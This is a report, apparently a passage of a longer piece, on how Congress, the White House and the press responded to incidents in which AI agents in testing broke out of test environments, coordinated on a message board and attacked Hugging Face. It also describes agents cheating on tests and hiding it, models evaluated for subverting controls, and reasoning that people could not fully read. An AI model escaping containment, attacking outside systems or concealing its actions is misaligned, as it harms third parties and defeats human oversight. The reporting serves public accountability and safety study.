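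The first test of the power to redact came three weeks later, on a different subject. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. This estimate is relevant to the question on self-improving AI that both companies had skipped. Anthropic was already using AI to speed up AI development and had not waited for the guarantee that members wanted.

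Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It used that right and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment about which one is correct. Members had hoped to avoid this by asking for the logs.

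OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo's assignment comes closest to what members asked OpenAI about models that undermine human control. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and everyday internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is also the closest OpenAI has come to providing the missing count of unauthorized actions, though attempts at subversion are a narrower category. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

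*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which Transluce spends six weeks on site to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Members had asked whether OpenAI had seen its agents cheat in other tests, and Transluce's work could help establish whether the company would have noticed.

OpenAI's arrangement with outside evaluators is weaker than Anthropic's with METR. Altman pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic and give outside evaluators employee-level access, but each OpenAI assessor works within an agreed scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the scheme does not meet Altman's pledge.

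The UK AISI incident was different because AISI had run the test and already held the logs. Members described the incident in both letters but asked no numbered question specifically about it. AISI published its own investigation alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so readers could compare the company's explanation with that of a government body that had seen the same evidence.

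## How did the Speaker, the White House and the press respond?

Johnson does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and his spokesman had not responded to requests for comment when MeriTalk covered it that week. Johnson said a good deal about AI regulation in general before and after August 10, and those remarks suggest how he probably saw the request.

### Johnson's position before and after the letter

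In the spring, Johnson wanted Congress to pass an AI law with light regulation. On March 20, he and four other House Republicans said that "Congress must take action" on a framework the Trump administration had released that day, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). Three of those four chaired the Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science committees, which could have held the hearings Democrats later requested. At a technology forum on March 24, Johnson promised to "regulate only where we must," according to Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2026).

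By early June, Johnson was expecting a national AI framework from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Johnson said it would not "over-regulate and stifle innovation" but would protect people from potential harms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026).

Altman was in Washington the same week. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he wanted Congress to pay for more AI testing at the Department of Commerce and to reject any requirement that companies get federal approval before releasing a model. Johnson met him, called the meeting very good and productive, and described a "light touch" framework meant to prevent some of the technology's harms. The Next Web later pointed out that Johnson had already met one of the witnesses the Democrats were asking him to help bring before Congress. But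 the meeting was more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so Altman can't have answered the signers' main questions there.

Pressure on Johnson grew in September, mostly because Amodei published an essay on September 12 proposing that companies slow AI development, and several other AI leaders agreed. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

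Johnson declined in two television interviews on September 13. He said companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that he hoped to bring their leaders together with Trump and members of Congress. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). The House went home early that week and was not due back until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

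Johnson had his meeting with the executives on September 29, over lunch at the White House. The guests included Amodei, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. That morning, Johnson had told CNBC "I hope it's voluntary" when talking about safety rules (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). The executives signed voluntary commitments, which Johnson summarized as strong internal controls with internal and external review. He said Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

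Seven weeks after the letter, Johnson had helped gather some of the executives the signers wanted to question, but they met in private and nobody was under oath. The public accounts of the discussion came from people who had been in the room, and Johnson's was glowing. He spoke of "great agreement in the room" and said the companies were "fiercely dedicated" to safety, according to the transcript his office published in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). He did not mention the break-ins in the published part of his remarks that dealt with safety.

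### The case for holding back

Johnson's best argument is that the technology changes quickly. In February 2024 he set up a bipartisan House task force, which worked for almost a year and published principles and ideas for legislation. A bipartisan Senate group published a 31-page statement that May. Johnson said on September 29 that the leading companies had moved so far ahead that much of this work was already obsolete.

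The break-ins partly support Johnson's position. A law drafted in 2024 would probably not have anticipated hundreds of agents organizing themselves on a message board, and Congress is slow to correct a law that turns out badly. Johnson also said that the companies had "very different ideas" about what the rules should be, and that Congress was less qualified than the people building the models. He has long warned against overregulating the market.

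Johnson also told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," as quoted in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026). An American pause would bind only American companies. If Chinese developers took the lead during it, the most dangerous models might come from companies that Congress can't regulate or summon. This is a serious objection to a moratorium, but a weaker one to narrower rules, such as requiring developers to check that a test environment is closed.

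Johnson's argument from existing law is less convincing. He told CNBC that product liability law applies directly to AI companies and would keep "everybody in check." Product liability generally concerns goods that a company sells or distributes, but the OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that nobody could buy. A victim could sue for negligence instead, but would need to find out what the company's staff knew and when, which is what the signers wanted Congress to ask about.

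Democrats objected to relying on voluntary rules, with Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would really put safety ahead of their shareholders' profits. Some evidence supports Johnson's position. The night before the White House lunch, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not met the company's safety standard. But holding back a release would not have prevented the break-ins, which happened during testing.

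These are all arguments against passing a law too quickly, but the letter asked for hearings. A hearing imposes no rules and would not slow down American companies, so the point about China hardly applies. If members of Congress know less than the companies do, questioning the companies is an ordinary way to learn, and questioning several chief executives together would show where they disagree. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, a Republican who also urged caution, said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner," and open hearings would meet both conditions.

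That reply is strong but incomplete. Casar and his colleagues wanted the hearings to cover "the types of regulation required," and wrote that "Congress must act." A Speaker who hopes for voluntary rules could reasonably expect such hearings to build support for mandatory ones. Members might also press for technical details that would help other attackers, although a committee could hear that testimony in private.

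### Trump's statements

The Trump administration had said very little in public about the break-ins by the time of the letter. Three days earlier, the president had complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business," according to Rozen. He had also said he wanted some guardrails, but warned that too much action could hold back American companies competing with China.

He was harsher in September. On September 14, after Amodei's essay, he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy," according to the Associated Press story *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026). At the White House two weeks later, a reporter asked him why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied. The joint commitment he and the executives signed that day left more room for Congress, since it allowed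 that turning its steps into law might make sense over time.

A president cannot stop a House committee from holding a hearing, so Trump's opposition mattered because of its effect on other Republicans. The Associated Press reported that Johnson had "largely deferred to the White House" on AI, and a committee chair who summoned Altman or Amodei would have risked looking disloyal shortly before an election. Even so, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI in early September.

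### How the press covered the letter

Megan Cassella of CNBC was the first to report the letter, according to The Next Web. By 10:40 that morning in Washington, the regulatory news service MLex had published a summary, *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (MLex, 2026), which gave the correct number of signers, 19.

Reuters concentrated on the letters to the companies. Its reporter, Rozen, wrote that lawmakers thought Congress should hold hearings, but attributed this view to the letters to Altman and Amodei. The article did not mention the letter to Johnson or the request for testimony under oath.

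The Next Web covered all three letters and gave the most attention to whether the request could work. It explained that members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, so the signers needed Johnson or a Republican chair. This is correct, but it omits the minority's option of forcing a committee vote on a subpoena. The article also called the two letters to the companies the ones "nobody read," even though it credited Reuters with reporting them.

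Specialist outlets emphasized what suited their readers. Common Dreams, a progressive site, quoted the letter at length alongside Sanders's call for a pause and included no opposing view. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, placed the letter in the wider debate in Washington. In Becker's Hospital Review, *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* quoted the line about hospitals and banks and noted that hospitals increasingly use AI agents in clinical and administrative work, but gave no example of an AI agent attacking a hospital.

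Several reports got the numbers wrong. The online description of *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) refers to letters "signed by 51 House Democrats." The two letters to the companies had 51 signatures in total, as the article's subheading correctly states. But some members signed both, so there were only 29 signers, about one in seven House Democrats rather than nearly a quarter. Becker's counted 20 signers on the letter to Johnson, which had 19. Greg Casar's office also made a mistake, announcing the letter to Anthropic as a demand that "OpenAI disclose additional information."

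Reuters, MeriTalk and Stanciuc made a more important error when they wrote that both companies' models had escaped or broken out of their test environments. Only OpenAI's had, though the signers' wording made this easy to get wrong. Becker's avoided the error by writing that the models had "breached outside organizations during security tests," which is true of both companies' models.

### Comment from everyone else

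Few people outside the press seem to have commented on the request for hearings. Altman and Amodei had not responded publicly when MeriTalk published its article, though their companies later replied to the letters addressed to them. MeriTalk, The Next Web, Common Dreams and Becker's quoted no Republican committee chair, Democratic leader, AI safety group or outside critic on whether the House should hold the hearings.

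The Next Web came closest to criticism, saying that the questions to the companies "land closer to the evidence than the hearing request does." It reasoned that a hearing needs a Republican chair to agree, while a letter needs only a company willing to answer. Letters are faster for that reason, but a company that answers voluntarily can also skip the awkward questions, as both companies did.

The break-ins themselves drew a much bigger reaction than the letter, including from Republicans. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the Hugging Face attack. Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for government use, told a conference the week of OpenAI's disclosure that "our world kind of unequivocally changed." Neither he nor the attorneys general were responding to the letter, which did not yet exist when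 Waterman spoke.

The same caution applies to House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who had signed none of the three August letters. On September 13 he called for "decisive action now" to slow AI development, citing the chief executives' recent acknowledgments of the need to slow down. They had made those statements voluntarily and not under oath.

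## What did Congress do about the incidents, and have the chief executives testified?

As of early December 2026, neither Altman nor Amodei appears to have testified before Congress about the break-ins, and no committee appears to have subpoenaed either of them. Altman turned down an invitation to a Senate hearing on September 30, the closest Congress came to what the House Democrats had requested. Both men had testified about AI policy in earlier years, and Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025).

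### The hearing without Altman

Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that oversees disaster management, titled the September hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks." Hawley said Altman had declined to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). None of the five witnesses Liu quoted worked for an AI developer, though Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, used to be a researcher at OpenAI. The signers of the letter to Johnson had wanted to hear from both executives and independent experts, but the senators heard only from experts.

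Chris Painter, the president of METR, told them that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. By that count, roughly one in eight agents joined the message board and one in fourteen took part in the attack. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on their tests and hide it. But METR's investigators had not studied what OpenAI's managers knew or decided, which is where Altman's absence mattered most.

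A good part of the hearing was about who should pay when AI causes harm. Hawley wanted a simple rule, "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that victims might already be able to sue for negligence or under product liability and consumer protection laws, but he expected a lot of confusing case law. Criminal law is harder to apply because prosecutors traditionally have to prove intent. Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, for cases where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. His proposal is narrower than Hawley's rule and probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt and a website for AI developers is not obviously critical infrastructure.

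Another witness gave some support to the fear about hospitals and banks in the letter to Johnson. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A person directed this attack, whereas OpenAI's agents chose their own target, but the case shows that essential services may have little protection against such systems.

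Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was only partly in English and that they could not fully understand. Even a committee that obtained every log from the incidents might therefore struggle to read some of them.

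The senators disagreed about China, but not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate without controls. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was more concerned that nobody knew how many incidents companies had not reported.

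A court may get evidence from OpenAI before Congress does. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It wants a judge to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." If the case goes forward, the group's lawyers could demand documents and question employees under oath, though OpenAI could ask the judge to keep much of that material confidential.

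### Meetings in private, and an invitation from Australia

Altman had been willing to discuss the attack with lawmakers privately. He was due to meet Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in the last week of July, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reported that he had met lawmakers and talked about the breach by July 30. The House Democrats wrote to Johnson less than two weeks later to ask for answers that the public could hear and that prosecutors could act on if they were false, which the private meetings had not provided.

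Australian senators also asked Altman and Amodei to appear, after an OpenAI agent in June got into a statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Neither would attend the October 1 hearing in Canberra, according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI blamed the short notice. Anthropic asked for another date for the same reason, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, and said it would send other executives. OpenAI planned to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different parliamentary committee five days later, which had not asked for either chief executive. Anthropic had also sent a deputy when House Republicans wanted Amodei to appear in 2025. A US committee that invites Altman or Amodei without compelling them to appear will probably get other executives instead.

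Congress can get a technology executive to appear when enough Republicans want him there. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang at hearings in the House and the Senate about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China despite US export controls. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described the members' tone as "spectacular vitriol." Republicans controlled both chambers then, as they had in August. The signers of the letter to Johnson had lacked Republican anger at the companies, which no change in the rules would have created.

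### The requests made before August 10

On July 23, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a bipartisan "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That power is useful only if someone tells the government that a model is out of control. OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until it was over, so officials could hardly have ordered a shutdown in time. Congress had not enacted the bill by December, and Hashim and colleagues did not include it in their count of serious proposals for regulating advanced AI.

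Ogles and Ramirez requested a briefing in a letter to Altman dated July 31 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) and announced the request three days later. They objected that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time." They also wrote that safeguards had kept Hugging Face from analyzing the attack with commercial AI models, a problem that the letter to Johnson left out.

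The letter contains no numbered questions, no request for documents and no deadline. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats said only that the two wanted the briefing as soon as possible. Neither the committee nor OpenAI seems to have announced that it took place. It may have happened behind closed doors, but the public has learned nothing from the request.

### Sanders asks for a pause

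On August 10, Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than the House Democrats, who wanted the executives to testify, and asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to stop developing new models. None of their companies agreed to a general pause. OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some training in August for security work, but there is no sign that they did so because of Sanders.

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). The speakers were the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Cotra could tell senators more about the agents' behavior than almost anyone outside OpenAI. The briefing was closed to the public, however, and the letter to Johnson had mainly asked for public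 hearings.

Sanders also announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported. Sponsoring the bill made it harder for him to present the hearings he had requested a month earlier as an open inquiry into regulation, and gave a Republican chair another reason to refuse them. He could fairly reply that, after requesting the hearings, he had learned a good deal from OpenAI's technical report and its incomplete answers to his letter.

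### Hawley's investigation

Hawley wrote to Altman on September 9. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Reuters story, and Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* both give that date, though CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* puts the letter a day earlier. The Law360 article also mentions letters from more than one member of the subcommittee. Hawley asked 16 questions and wanted answers by October 1. He also asked for internal communications, technical records and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions, so his request went further into OpenAI's management than the House Democrats' 23 questions.

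Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report and that the outside investigators had seen too little of what came before and after the attack. The second complaint is correct. He also asked what would happen if agents broke into banks or utilities, and who would be liable. The House Democrats wanted nearly the same things on these points.

OpenAI referred reporters to its "extensive investigation" and "detailed report." Neither OpenAI nor Hawley appears to have published answers to the 16 questions. Hawley held his hearing on September 30, one day before the answers were due, so the senators had to question their witnesses without them unless OpenAI replied early.

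Hawley was the first Republican in Congress to open a formal investigation, but the pressure on OpenAI was already bipartisan because Ogles had joined Ramirez almost six weeks earlier. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* argued that Hawley's involvement made it bipartisan, but correctly cautioned that his sixteen questions and deadline were not a subpoena.

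On September 10, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, made a separate request. ABC News reported that he wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess its models. He cited the Hugging Face attack as the reason. This access would help officials judge the next model, but it would not explain why staff had let the tests continue.

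### Reckless or negligent?

The House Democrats had raised "potential negligence" as a question. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless," and Axios' *Scoop* explains that he meant its failure to act more forcefully after staff learned that the agents were misbehaving. Recklessness is the more serious charge because it generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, whereas a negligent person may not have noticed the danger. In many states, a jury can award damages to punish recklessness on top of what the victim lost.

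Hawley had better evidence than the House Democrats, who wrote their letter before OpenAI had disclosed the warnings it missed. The Next Web wrote that his charge "is not speculative" because it rests on OpenAI's own account.

That goes a little too far, because OpenAI's account shows that some employees knew what the agents were doing, but not that the people who could have stopped the tests understood the danger. The repairs after the July 5 alert look more like an inadequate precaution than indifference to a known risk. Hawley's strongest evidence is from June 27, when on-call staff let the run continue, but even that depends on what they thought the agents could do.

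On the public evidence, negligence is much easier to argue than recklessness, though the internal messages Hawley requested could change that. According to The Next Web, it is still unknown why OpenAI restarted the evaluations, who approved the restart, and whether anyone passed along the observation from late May. Neither charge has led to a finding, and Hawley accused only OpenAI.

### What the proposed laws would change

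Most of the bills members discussed in the autumn dealt with AI safety in general. Only parts of them would have given the government more information about such incidents or made developers pay for them.

On the day of Hawley's letter, OpenAI itself called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web. It also supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee on a bipartisan bill. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* on September 14 that Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they thought the talks might leave the industry to police itself. The talks had produced no law by December. A notice requirement would have helped here only if it applied as soon as any employee saw a model break the rules. If it applied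 only once executives understood what had happened, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until late July.

By December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they would do different things about a break-in during testing:

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | How it might apply to the break-ins |
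|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers could still choose their own precautions |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Requires approval before release, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Covers models used only inside a company, and makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties |

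The SAFE AI Act fits the incidents best. Government evaluators working inside OpenAI might have heard about the message board in May. Hugging Face could have sued without first proving what OpenAI's employees knew, if courts read the liability provision as broadly as Hashim and colleagues describe it. But government evaluators don't guarantee safe testing, as the UK AI Security Institute's own incident shows.

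Unlike the other two bills, the draft also has a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. All three proposals will expire if this Congress does not pass them before the next one begins on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### What the election changes

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two days later they were on course for more than 250 of the 435 House seats and at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for companies, *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). Democrats have chosen Hakeem Jeffries as their candidate for Speaker. From January, Democratic chairs will decide which hearings to hold and whom to subpoena, so the signers of the letter will no longer need Johnson or any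 other Republican to get hearings.

The election result makes hearings easier to achieve than laws, because a president can veto a bill but not a subpoena. President Trump responded on election night with the single word "VETO," and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds they would need in each chamber to override him. Morrison Foerster expects committees across Congress to hold hearings with AI leaders for much the same reason, and warns companies that anything they hand over may become public. Disclosure would suit the House Democrats, who have been asking for the logs since August.

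Robert Garcia of California is the incoming chairman of the Oversight Committee, and Jamie Raskin of Maryland is in line to lead the Judiciary Committee. Garcia may be more important for this request, because his committee's current rules would let him subpoena Altman without consulting Republicans. Casar sits on the Oversight Committee and could question the witnesses if he keeps his seat. Ramirez would be an obvious choice to chair the cybersecurity subcommittee, but any subpoena would have to come from the full Homeland Security Committee or its chair.

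In the Senate, Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and Kim is the natural successor. Kim could continue the investigation, drop it, or turn it toward the unreported incidents that worried him at the hearing. He has already called for one chief executive, Huang, to testify under oath.

Nvidia may be the biggest competitor for the committees' attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate, and its newest entries on November 24 were all about the chipmaker. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company. Casar and Becca Balint, another signer of the letter to Johnson, were among the Democrats who reacted to Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive.

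Democrats also have many plans unrelated to AI. In June, Garcia's priorities were the Epstein files, the Trump family's businesses and cuts to the federal workforce, according to *Democrats Vow 'Day One' Epstein Hearings if They Flip House* (Neukam, 2026). *Democrats pledge 'aggressive' oversight agenda of Trump* (Bullis, 2026) reported that after the election, Democrats at a progressive gathering promised "aggressive" oversight of Trump and said they would go to court if the White House evaded subpoenas. Even within AI, Morrison Foerster expects much of the scrutiny to focus on chip exports and the energy costs of data centers. Altman and Amodei are more likely to testify before a committee in 2027 than they were in August, but members may spend most of the time on electricity bills.

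The new committees cannot issue subpoenas until they have organized and adopted their rules, which Morrison Foerster expects early in the year. Incoming chairs can already write to companies and ask them to preserve records. The most important records to preserve for these incidents are OpenAI's internal messages from May 26 to July 7, when its staff saw the warnings and the tests continued.
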